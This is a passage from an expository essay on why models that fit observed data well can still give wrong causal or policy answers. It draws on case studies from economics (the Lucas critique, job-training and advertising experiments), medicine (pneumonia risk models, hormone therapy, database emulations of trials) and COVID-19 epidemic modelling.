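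Adams and Hansen's result concerns an adjusted association. Whether that association is causal depends on what else influences the disease. Suppose people usually inherit the variant under study together with a nearby, unrecorded variant that causes the disease. The variant under study will then appear harmful even after adjustment for ancestry, and even if the factor model fits all the recorded variants perfectly.

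## Cases from economics

Economists can sometimes check a well-fitting model against a later policy change or a randomised experiment. Many models have failed such checks, including some fitted to thousands of characteristics of each person.

### Forecasts that fail when policy changes

By the early 1970s, the main forecasting models of the US economy included a *Phillips curve*, in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment and higher output. Economists used these models to estimate how far a government could reduce unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas agreed that the models forecast well over short periods, but argued that this accuracy was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy.

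Lucas illustrated the argument with a model of sellers in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. If the price is higher than expected, demand for that product may have risen, which makes it worth producing more, or all prices may have risen, which does not. Sellers can't tell which, so they increase production a little. Averaged over all markets, output is

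$$y_t=\theta\beta\,(p_t-\bar p_t)+\bar y_t,\qquad \theta=\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2},$$

where *y* is output, *p* is the general price level, $\bar p$ is the level that sellers expected and $\bar y$ is normal output, all in logarithms. β measures how strongly sellers respond to a rise in their own relative price, τ² is the variance of relative prices, and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level. If inflation varies randomly around a steady average π, sellers expect prices to rise by π, and the equation becomes

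$$y_t=\theta\beta\,(p_t-p_{t-1})-\theta\beta\pi+\bar y_t.$$

An economist who regresses output on inflation will find a stable relation. Suppose β is 1, the two variances are equal and inflation averages 2%. The slope is then 0.5, so in a year with 6% inflation output is about 2% above normal. But if the government raises average inflation to 6%, sellers come to expect it, the intercept falls, and output returns to normal. If the new policy also doubles the typical size of price surprises, σ² quadruples and the slope falls to 0.2. Held-out data from years under the old policy would not show the change in the intercept or the slope.

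Lucas thought forecasters' habits showed that their coefficients were already drifting. They rarely used data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and adjusted intercepts to cancel recent errors. These habits improve forecasts for the next few months even if the underlying relation keeps changing. According to Lucas, Phillips curves had roughly forecast the start of the inflation then under way, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed.

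In another example, Lucas estimated how large the error could be. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effect of a tax credit for investment, assuming that firms would expect it to be permanent. Governments often meant such credits to be temporary, and a firm that expects a credit to end has a reason to buy equipment sooner. Lucas calculated that a credit that was absent for five years on average and then lasted for one would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit. If the credit came and went constantly, the ratio would be about 7. These figures assume that firms adjust their equipment fully within a year, and Lucas expected slower adjustment to reduce them.

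Measured shifts have been harder to find. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) searched a large citation index for articles citing Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also tested whether the equation for Britain's demand for money changed when the processes driving its inputs changed, and concluded it did not. They report that many other studies reached the same conclusion about other economic relations. This is good evidence that some equations still hold after policy changes, but weaker evidence that a given equation will hold after the next change, because a shift can go undetected in a short data series and a new policy may differ more from past policies than those did from each other.

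### Rival theories with the same history

Sargent (1975) showed in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* that two theories can fit an economy's history equally well but recommend different policies. His *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* explains the result more plainly, and a small example with invented numbers reproduces it.

Let *y* be the deviation of output from its trend and *m* the deviation of the money supply from its trend. The central bank has always followed the rule *m*_t = −0.4*y*_{t−1} + ε_t, where ε is random. In the "all money" theory, any change in the money supply affects output:

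$$y_t=0.5\,m_t+0.8\,y_{t-1}+u_t.$$

In the "surprise" theory, only unexpected changes do:

$$y_t=0.5\,(m_t-\mathbb{E}_{t-1}m_t)+0.6\,y_{t-1}+u_t.$$

Under the bank's rule, people expect the money supply to be −0.4*y*_{t−1}. Substituting this into the surprise equation gives the all-money equation exactly, with the same random term *u*. The theories are therefore observationally equivalent as long as the bank keeps to this rule.

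If the all-money theory is true, the bank should switch to *m*_t = −1.6*y*_{t−1}. This cancels the effect of last period's output and reduces the variance of output by 64% compared with a constant money supply. If the surprise theory is true, people will anticipate any predictable rule, so all such rules give the same variance.

The theories do make different predictions about data from before and after a change of rule. Neftci and Sargent found such a change in the United States in 1965 and tested which equation stayed the same. The probability of seeing a change that large by chance was 0.002 for the all-money equation and 0.062 for the surprise equation, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In data from 1919 to 1940, with a change of rule after 1929, the probabilities were 0.008 for the all-money equation and 0.076 for the surprise equation. These results favour the surprise theory, but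 only narrowly, because its equation nearly failed the test both times. Sargent called the evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular".

### Unemployment and unrecorded differences between people

People who have been out of work for a long time are less likely to find a job in the next month. Long unemployment may itself reduce their chances, for example because their skills fade. Or, as with the accident counts discussed earlier, people may differ from the start, and those with the best chances find work first. Suppose half of a group of newly unemployed workers have a 50% chance of finding a job each month, the other half have a 10% chance, and these chances never change. In the first month, 30% of the group will find work, then 24% of those remaining in the second month and 19% in the third. A group of identical workers whose chances fell from 30% to 24% to 19% would produce the same records.

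Economists often handle unrecorded differences by assuming that they follow a convenient distribution. Heckman and Singer showed in *A Method for Minimizing the Impact of Distributional Assumptions in Econometric Models for Duration Data* (1984) that the resulting estimates can depend heavily on which distribution the economist picks.

The choice of model can affect even the estimated effect of something that the data record. In an invented example, a lottery decides who receives unemployment benefits. The share of people still out of work after *t* months is exp(−0.5√*t*) without benefits and exp(−0.35√*t*) with them, or 37% and 50% after four months. If all workers are identical, these curves imply that each person's rate of finding work declines over time and that benefits lower it by 30%. But exactly the same curves would result if each person's rate stayed constant, rates varied between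 people according to a very skewed distribution called the Lévy distribution, and benefits lowered every rate by 51%.

The two models give different predictions for a policy of paying benefits only after four months. Without any benefits, 22% of people would still be out of work at nine months. The policy would raise this to 26% under the first model and 28% under the second. An economist could exclude the second model by assuming that the average rate of finding work is finite, but the records do not show whether it is.

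Heckman and Singer's remedy was to estimate the shape of the distribution along with the rest of the model, instead of assuming it. In practice, the estimate consists of a few groups of workers with different rates. For a sample of unemployed workers, the method's results agreed with the standard economic theory of job search, while those of the conventional methods did not. This is a weaker check than an experiment, because the theory could be wrong.

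### A training programme and its experiment

In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme in the United States offered up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, such as former drug addicts and women receiving welfare. The evaluation covered about 6,600 people and randomly assigned roughly half of them to a control group. LaLonde (1986) used the programme to test the methods economists relied on when they had no experiment. He kept the people who had received training, replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, and checked whether regressions could recover the experimental result.

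The regressions mostly failed to reproduce the experiment's results. The experiment showed that training raised annual earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women, as Imbens and Xu (2024) recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. The regressions often gave large negative effects with modest standard errors, and their results varied widely with the choice of variables and survey. Tests of fit did little to identify the regressions closest to the experiment. Models with a separate equation for who joins the programme did somewhat better, but their estimates also varied a lot.

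One difficulty was that the people in the surveys were very different from the men in the experiment. The men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, compared with $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. Using a regression to estimate what the trainees would have earned without training therefore meant extending a straight line fitted mostly to people who were much better off.

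Dehejia and Wahba (1999) argued that better methods could come close to the experimental estimate. They used the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, for whom that estimate was $1,794. For each person they estimated a *propensity score*, the probability of being in the programme given their recorded characteristics. They then compared trainees only with survey members who had similar scores. Their estimates came close to the experimental one, which they attributed to discarding the survey members who were not comparable to the trainees.

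Imbens and Xu reanalysed the same data with a range of modern methods. The raw difference in earnings between the trainees and people in the full survey was −$8,497, but every method gave a positive effect with the larger survey. After they restricted the sample to comparable people, all the estimates were close to the new experimental figure of $1,911.

Results from the other survey were less encouraging. The estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 in the full sample. After Imbens and Xu restricted the sample to comparable people, all the estimates were negative, while the experimental estimate was $306. The samples were too small to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference. For LaLonde's original sample of men, most modern methods agreed fairly well once the groups were comparable, but most of their estimates were negative. Agreement between methods was therefore weak evidence that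 they were right.

Imbens and Xu also ran a *placebo test*, which looks for an effect where none is possible. They estimated the effect of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. Every method that used survey data found a large negative "effect", while the experimental data gave an effect close to zero. Failing the test does not prove that the main estimates are wrong, because the test has to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, and adjusting for them may remove the bias. But even the successful estimates rest on an assumption that the test does not support.

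Some of the successful methods were also accurate only for the average effect. In the experiment, the estimated effects for men with different characteristics ranged from −$236 to $3,817. One method that used the full larger survey got the average nearly right, but its estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102.

Other nonexperimental data have done better on similar placebo tests. Imbens and Xu applied such tests to a study of how lottery prizes affected the earnings of players in Massachusetts. The data included six years of earnings before the win, and the tests supported the study's assumptions.

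### Advertising with thousands of recorded characteristics

LaLonde's data included only a few facts about each person, so a natural response is to record more and adjust for them more flexibly. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested this approach on 663 advertising experiments at Facebook, with about 7.9 billion records and more than 5,000 characteristics of each user. In each experiment, Facebook randomly chose a control group that could not see the advertisement. Some people in the other group did not see it either, because seeing it depended on how they used the site and which advertisers won the automated auctions for space on their screens.

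Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and compared users who had seen the advertisement with eligible users who had not. They adjusted for the recorded characteristics in two ways, by matching on propensity scores and by double machine learning, which combines predictions of who sees an advertisement with predictions of who responds. They used neural networks to make the predictions, then compared the results with those of the experiments.

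The table shows the median *lift*, the percentage by which an advertisement raised the rate of some action among the people who saw it.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than matching, but its median estimate of lift for late actions was still almost five times the experimental figure. Facebook tends to show advertisements to people who are likely to respond, so those who see them would often have bought more than others even without the advertisements. Small errors in adjusting for this can greatly change the estimated lift. If 1.05% of people who see an advertisement buy the product and 1% would have bought it anyway, the lift is 5%. An analyst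 who puts that 1% at 0.85% will report a lift of 24%.

Gordon and colleagues concluded that this was more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook's records lacked much of the information that had determined each auction at the time, and more flexible models could not recover it from the characteristics that remained. The methods did better in some conditions, such as when more users had not seen the advertisement, but not well enough to replace experiments.

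### When different estimators answer different questions

When economists fit a model they know is false, their choice of fitting method changes what they are estimating, as Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) point out in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*.

In the earlier example, half of the unemployed workers have a 50% chance of finding work each month and half have a 10% chance. An economist wrongly assumes that everyone has the same constant chance. The average spell of unemployment is six months, which implies a monthly chance of 1/6, or about 17%. But 30% of people find work in the first month, which implies a chance of 30%. The model is *over-identified* because it has one unknown and two facts to match, and no single value matches both.

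Maximum likelihood gives 17%. Matching a weighted mix of the two facts can give anything from 17% to 30%. If the model were true, all these methods would converge to the same number, and the economist could choose the most precise method. Because the model is false, each method converges to its own pseudo-true value. An official who wants to know the total cost of benefits needs the 17% estimate, while one who wants to know how many of the newly unemployed will find work next month needs the 30% estimate.

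Andrews and colleagues found that many economists already choose estimators with misspecification in mind. They reviewed 36 papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2020 to 2024 that fitted models by matching averages and similar statistics. In 22 of them the model was over-identified, and 14 of those reported no results using the weights that would give the most precise estimates if the model were correct. Some authors chose weights to suit their question, such as giving more weight to large trade flows in a model of world trade. Only three of the 36 papers reported a formal test of whether the model could match all its targets, though 25 used informal checks such as plots.

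This freedom also lets researchers choose weights that produce the answer they want. The *J*-statistic measures how far a model is from matching all its targets, relative to sampling error. Andrews and colleagues proved that when the errors in the model are about as large as the sampling error, the range of estimates available at a given standard error is proportional to the square root of *J*. A researcher can also choose weights that put the estimate at least √*J* standard errors away from any value they want to reject. If *J* is 9, the estimate can be put at least three standard errors away, and two are usually enough to publish. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report *J* and explain their choice of weights, though a low *J* does not rule out structural misspecification.

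### Structural models that predicted well

Economists still need structural models despite these failures. A government considering an untried policy has no record of its results, so any forecast has to assume that something will stay the same. Lucas recommended modelling how people's behaviour depends on the policy they face, and thought this could give good forecasts for policies that follow stable, well-understood rules.

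Before the Bay Area Rapid Transit rail system (BART) opened around San Francisco in the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden and colleagues fitted a choice model to commuters' existing journeys by car and bus. They assumed that people would weigh the time and cost of a train journey in much the same way. The model predicted that 6.3% of commuters would use BART, while the official forecast was 15%. The actual share was 6.2%. McFadden later acknowledged that such a close match was partly luck, given the model's margin of error, but the model was still far more accurate than the official forecast.

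A model by Tunuguntla (2021), described by Gordon and colleagues, has also succeeded in advertising. It represents how users' behaviour changes with the amount an advertiser bids, and predicts what users would have done if the bid had been zero. Its estimate closely matched the result of an experiment. Tunuguntla had built the bidding system himself and so had detailed records of each auction, which large advertising platforms often do not keep.

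## Cases from medicine and epidemiology

Doctors give more care to patients who seem to need it, so medical records mix the effects of treatment with the reasons for giving it. But medicine has many randomised trials, so researchers can often check how wrong an analysis of such records was.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and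 perfect ranking scores 1.

A method that produced readable rules, but was less accurate than neural networks, learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below average. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. The researchers were sure the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't see what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned.

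Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each of 46 features, plus a few terms for pairs of features. On held-out patients it had the highest AUC of the five methods compared, at 0.86. In this model too, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

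Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, but 20% would die at home. If every asthmatic patient in the records received intensive care, the best forecast for new patients under the same care is 5%. A million more such records would support that forecast but provide no evidence of the 20% risk at home. The readable model also showed a drop in risk above age 100, which Caruana and colleagues attributed to mild overfitting, since very few patients were that old. In that case, more data would probably correct the error.

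An expert can remove the asthma term or change its sign by hand. This makes the model safer for deciding whom to admit but less accurate on held-out records. Caruana (2022) explains in the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that predicting the asthma pattern raises accuracy on the test set. Caruana also calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to forecast deaths under existing care.

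### Forecasts that come true because doctors act on them

If a hospital had used the asthma model to send patients home, more asthmatic patients would have died than the model forecast, so staff might have noticed the error. The error in the lung-cancer model described earlier is harder to notice, because withholding radiotherapy makes its forecasts of early death come true.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have fast-growing tumours, and the hospital has always given everyone radiotherapy. Six months later, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours are alive, compared with 70% of the others. A model that ranks patients by tumour growth has an AUC of 0.65. The hospital then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because the model gives them poor forecasts, and their survival falls to 20%. The AUC rises to 0.75, although the new policy has only done harm.

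*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves a general version of this for a model with one yes-or-no feature. If a treatment helps both groups of patients, and a hospital that used to treat everyone starts treating only those with good forecasts, the model's AUC will stay the same or rise, however accurate the model was initially. According to the paper, doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid treating patients whose outlook is poor.

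A model can also help patients while its measured accuracy falls. If the hospital had treated nobody and then began treating patients with fast-growing tumours, their survival would rise from 20% to 40%. The AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.65, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Another common check is *calibration*, which means that, for example, 40% of patients with a 40% survival forecast survive. Both the harmful and the helpful policy fail this check, because only 20% of patients with a 40% forecast survive under the harmful policy, and 40% of patients with a 20% forecast survive under the helpful one. The paper proves that in its setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then using it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Refitting the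 harmful model to the new records would restore its calibration, but the patients would still go untreated.

Under the paper's simple assumptions, a hospital can tell whether a model harms or benefits patients by combining the change in AUC with knowledge of whom it treated before using the model. The paper's preferred test is a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. The paper found that guidance from American and European regulators focused instead on monitoring predictive performance.

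### When treatment changes the reasons for treatment

Researchers estimating a treatment's effect usually adjust for the factors that guided doctors' choices. This is difficult when patients take a drug for years, because the drug affects the test results doctors use to decide whether to continue it. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* gives the example of doctors who interrupt HIV treatment after seeing symptoms of pneumonia, which also predict how the patient will fare.

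An invented example shows how this *treatment-confounder feedback* misleads an analyst. HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells. At a first visit, doctors give a drug to a random half of their patients. By the second visit, 40% of the treated patients and 80% of the untreated ones have a low CD4 count. Doctors then give the drug to 90% of patients with low counts and 10% of the rest. Among patients with low counts, 30% die if they receive the drug at the second visit and 40% die if they don't. Among the others, 5% die with the drug and 10% without it. The first dose affects survival only through its effect on the CD4 count.

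An analyst wants to compare taking the drug at both visits with never taking it:

| Method | Death rate, drug at both visits | Death rate, no drug |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two groups directly | 26% | 19% |
| Adjust for the count at the second visit | 20% | 28% |
| Weight by the probability of treatment | 15% | 34% |

The last row is correct. The direct comparison makes the drug look harmful because doctors gave the second dose mainly to sicker patients. Adjusting for the count compares patients with equal counts and then averages over everyone, 60% of whom have low counts. This removes the bias caused by doctors' preference for treating sicker patients, but also removes the benefit of the first dose, which worked by keeping counts up.

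Adjustment can even make a useful drug look harmful. Suppose half of patients have a fast-progressing infection that nobody has recorded, and they have low counts with or without the first dose. The other half have a slow-progressing infection and have low counts only if untreated. Among patients with low counts, all of the treated and half of the untreated have the fast form. Suppose also that the death rate is 50% for fast cases, 10% for slow cases with low counts, and 5% for slow cases with normal counts. The first dose then lowers the overall death rate from 30% to 27.5%, but among patients with low counts, 50% of the treated die, compared with 30% of the untreated.

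A *marginal structural model* describes how the average outcome would change if everyone were given a particular treatment history. To fit it, the analyst weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received, given their earlier treatment and test results. Of 100 patients in the first example who took the first dose, 40 have low counts and 60 don't. Doctors repeat the drug for 36 of the 40 and 6 of the 60. The weights are 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, so the 36 patients stand for 40 and the 6 stand for 60. The weighted group has the mix of counts that treating everyone twice would have produced, and its death rate is 15%.

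Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000) used a marginal structural model to estimate the effect of zidovudine, an early HIV drug, on the death rate. The drug appeared to raise the death rate under standard methods but to lower it under their model. According to *Performance of the marginal structural cox model* (Lusivika-Nzinga, Selinger-Leneman and colleagues, 2017), researchers have also used such models to estimate the joint effect of two HIV treatments.

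The mistake in the second row of the table comes from how the analyst combined four correct death rates, so a better forecast of death would not have prevented it. Better prediction of doctors' decisions does help, because the weights depend on it. But weighting, like ordinary adjustment, fails if the records leave out a confounder. It would also fail if doctors had given the drug to every patient with a low count, because there would be no untreated patients with low counts to weight.

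### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone therapy relieves the symptoms of menopause, and by the 1990s many doctors believed that it also protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that American prescriptions for it rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. A 1998 summary of observational studies found that women taking oestrogen with progestin had 0.66 times other women's risk of coronary heart disease (95% interval 0.53 to 0.84). In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a trial that assigned more than 16,000 women to this combination or a placebo, found that women on the hormones had 1.29 times the risk of those on the placebo (95% interval 1.02 to 1.63).

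The confidence intervals from the observational studies and the trials do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Women who chose hormones may have been healthier or richer than those who didn't. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* cites a study in which adjusting for socioeconomic status brought the observational results close to those of the trials.

Another possible explanation is that the studies start counting at different times. A trial follows women from their first dose, while a study of women already taking hormones misses anyone who had a heart attack soon after starting. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 women will have a heart attack within ten years. Without hormones, ten have one each year. With hormones, 40 have one in the first year, and the other 60 are spread evenly over the next nine years. The hormones prevent no heart attacks but cause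 many to happen earlier. Yet if a study enrols women after a year of use and excludes those who have already had a heart attack, it will find that about 0.7% of users and 1.0% of non-users have one in the following year, so the hormones will appear to lower the risk by about 30%.

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, tested explanations of this kind on the Nurses' Health Study, a large observational study. They imitated the trial's design and its *intention-to-treat* analysis, which compares women by whether they started therapy, even if they later stopped. This removed much of the conflict with the trial, even though the nurses were not randomly assigned to treatment. Prentice (2008), in *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*, reviewed comparisons of trials and observational studies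 and concluded that both show an early rise in the risk of heart disease.

The earlier studies may have described current users accurately, so a model that predicted their heart attacks better would have given the same misleading answer. Researchers could address the trial's question with the same data by making a different comparison.

Some disagreement remains over why trials and observational studies of hormone therapy gave different results. Hodis, in *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008*, argues that therapy may do more harm than good in women who start after 60 and more than ten years after menopause. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* combined 26 trials and 47 observational studies published from 2000 to 2019. The observational studies still showed 21% fewer heart attacks among users, while the trials showed 14% more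 strokes. The women in the trials were older and had more underlying illness, so these results do not show how much of the difference is due to bias and how much to real variation in the therapy's effects.

### Database studies checked against trials

The hormone case may not be typical, because it became famous for the size of the conflict. The RCT-DUPLICATE project examined how often studies of routine records agree with trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's results for 32 drug trials. The team used three American databases of insurance claims. For each trial, it selected patients who met the entry criteria and had just started one of the drugs, then matched the groups on more than 100 characteristics. It registered every plan before comparing outcomes.

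| | All 32 trials | 16 closely imitated | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Full or partial agreement on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate within the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

Adjustment sometimes brought database estimates close to trial results. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, patients taking the drug had cardiovascular events at 0.87 times the rate of patients on placebo. The database estimate was 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after.

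In other cases, the records could not be used to study the same question as the trial. IMPACT, a trial in chronic lung disease, gave a ratio of 0.85, while the database gave 1.13. Patients in the trial had to stop their usual medication when they were randomised. Stopping it can itself cause flare-ups, and doctors rarely require this in ordinary practice. Three other trials started treatment in hospital, but insurance claims do not record drugs given there, so the database studies began after discharge and probably missed some of the early benefit. Linking the claims to hospital records could fix that problem by supplying the missing drug data, which a better model could not recover from the claims alone.

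Confounding was sometimes the more likely cause. In SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of another diabetes drug, the ratio was 1.00, but the database study found 0.81. Because the records contain no placebo group, the team compared the drug's users with patients on much cheaper drugs. The claims contained little information about wealth, so differences in wealth could have biased the result. The database study of ONTARGET, a trial of blood-pressure drugs, met the criteria for close imitation but still found a ratio of 0.83, compared with 1.01 in the trial.

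The overall agreement is encouraging, but the team had chosen trials that looked feasible to imitate, and it devised its measure of closeness after planning the main analysis. Removing one or two outlying trials produced correlations from 0.44 to 0.86. The team also predicted the results of two trials before they were public, and its predictions agreed with both results. One of these was a weak test because the trial's own interval was wide, from 0.59 to 2.79.

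A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found less agreement overall but the same pattern. It covered 106 pairs of trials and imitations, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 across all pairs and 0.83 among the 62 closer imitations. The two kinds of study gave almost the same effects on average, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which analysed 29 earlier reviews, also found little average difference, yet 43% of its comparisons showed differences that met its definition of extreme.

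Researchers without a trial for comparison can check for bias using *control outcomes*, whose relation to the drug is already known. RCT-DUPLICATE checked 35 of them, and 83% came out as expected. But five of the six failures were in database studies that agreed closely with their trials, so a failed check was a poor guide to whether the main result was wrong. Wang and Schneeweiss recommend first specifying the hypothetical trial that would answer the research question. This exposes differences in design before anyone sees the results, though it cannot reveal a confounder that the database never recorded.

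## COVID-19 models that fit case and death curves

In early 2020 most people who caught the coronavirus never took a test, and nobody had run a trial of a lockdown, so epidemiologists had to estimate the number of infections and the effect of restrictions largely from counts of cases and deaths. Several of their models matched those counts closely but differed on how many people had caught the virus or what had slowed its spread.

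### What an early epidemic curve leaves open

Many of these models build on the *SIR model*, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. If *s*, *i* and *r* are their shares of the population, the equations are

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=-\beta s i,\qquad \frac{di}{dt}=\beta s i-\gamma i,\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=\gamma i.$$

Here β is the number of people an infectious person would infect each day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infectious people recover, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. At the start of an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so *s* is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − γ. Early case counts therefore determine β − γ but not β or γ separately.

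| | β = 0.3, γ = 0.1 | β = 0.4, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average infectious period | 10 days | 5 days |
| Basic reproduction number | 3 | 2 |
| Herd-immunity threshold | 67% | 50% |
| Growth rate if contacts halve | 0.05 | 0 |

The *basic reproduction number*, *R*₀, is the number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible, and equals β/γ. The *herd-immunity threshold* is the share of people who must be immune before each case infects fewer than one other person on average. In this model it equals 1 − 1/*R*₀.

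Two epidemics can both double every three and a half days at first but respond differently to restrictions. If a government halves contacts between people, the first epidemic still grows, doubling every two weeks, while the second stops growing. Even without restrictions, the case counts would eventually differ because the epidemics run out of susceptible people at different points. A government that wants to act before then needs another kind of observation to tell them apart, such as how long patients remain infectious.

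Death counts alone also don't determine how many people have been infected. If the virus kills 1% of the people it infects, 1,000 deaths mean 100,000 infections. If it kills 0.1%, they mean a million. In a city of two million people, 100,000 infections is 5% of the population and a million is 50%, which would already be enough for herd immunity if *R*₀ were 2. As in the earlier prevalence example, both answers fit the data exactly.

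### How many people had already caught the virus

In March 2020, Lourenço, Paton and colleagues, in *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread*, fitted an SIR model to the first 15 days of COVID-19 deaths in the United Kingdom. In their model, the total number of deaths by day *t* is

$$\Lambda_t=N\rho\theta z_{t-\psi},$$

where *N* is the population, *z* is the share who have caught the virus, and ψ is the delay between infection and death, about 17 days. Only a share ρ of the population is vulnerable to severe disease, and θ, about 14%, is the chance that infection kills a vulnerable person. The overall fatality rate is therefore ρθ.

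Three versions of the model closely reproduced the deaths up to 19 March:

| Assumed *R*₀ | Assumed vulnerable share | Implied fatality rate | Infected by 19 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | about 1% | 0.14% | 36% |
| 2.75 | about 1% | 0.14% | 40% |
| 2.25 | about 0.1% | 0.014% | 68% |

With a lower fatality rate, the same number of deaths requires more infections, which the model can produce by starting the epidemic earlier. With an *R*₀ of 2.25 and an infectious period of four and a half days, infections grow tenfold in about eight days. The third version therefore started the epidemic about six days earlier than the first. Because deaths lag infections, the data mostly reflected infections from early March or before, so the shares infected by 19 March were extrapolations.

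Lourenço and colleagues concluded that the epidemic had already produced significant herd immunity in Britain and Italy. They reached this conclusion by assuming that very few people were vulnerable, and they showed that the estimated immunity depended on this assumption. They called for urgent antibody surveys, which can detect past infections even in people who never felt ill.

Other British data suggested a much smaller epidemic. Jit, Jombart and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating number of cases and spread of coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, used critical care admissions to estimate new cases on 23 March, with a median estimate of 114,000. If infections were growing at a rate of 0.2 a day, the total by then would have been about five times that, or less than 1% of the population. But estimating infections from admissions also requires an assumption about how many infections become severe.

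Antibody surveys provided a more direct check. The versions fitted to Italy's deaths implied that 60% to 80% of Italians had caught the virus by 6 March. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) assumed a higher fatality rate and estimated that only 4.6% had caught it by 4 May. Their estimate for Spain, 5.5%, closely matched the result of a large antibody survey there. Their estimates for Austria and Denmark also matched smaller surveys.

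Later surveys in Brazil gave direct estimates of the fatality rate. Buss, Prete and colleagues (2020), in *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon*, combined death records with antibody tests on blood donors. Depending on which deaths they counted, the virus killed 0.46% to 0.72% of the people it infected in São Paulo, and 0.17% to 0.28% in Manaus, which has a younger population. Even the lowest figure, 0.17%, is above the 0.14% in the first two British fits and about twelve times the rate in the third.

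### Many fits to the same Italian data

Even when a model is correct, more data on deaths may not reveal the number of hidden infections. Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022) distinguish two reasons for this in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*. The model may lack *structural identifiability*, which means that different parameter values produce exactly the same measured curves. It may also lack *practical identifiability*, which means that very different parameter values produce nearly the same curves, so small errors in the data can lead to large errors in the estimates.

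Gallo and colleagues fitted a model with nine groups of people to official Italian data, which covered four of the groups: people isolating at home, hospital patients, detected cases who recovered, and people who died. The other five, including undetected infections with and without symptoms, were latent variables. The team ran the fitting procedure 500 times from different starting guesses and kept the 40 results with a relative error of at most 1.4%. All 40 followed the official data closely but gave very different histories of the hidden infections. Gallo and colleagues concluded that this uncertainty made the model questionable for choosing policies.

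They also generated artificial data from a simpler model, so that they knew the right answer, and then fitted the same model to the numbers of symptomatic and recovered people. On average, the 65 best least-squares fits greatly overestimated infections without symptoms. A Bayesian analysis with uniform priors greatly underestimated them. The fitted model was the one that had generated the data, so misspecification caused neither error.

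Gallo and colleagues changed the parameters in the direction that affects the measured curves least, then calculated how far the hidden curves moved. In the artificial example, the hidden curves moved about 28 times as far as the measured ones. With other settings of the same model, the two moved about equally far.

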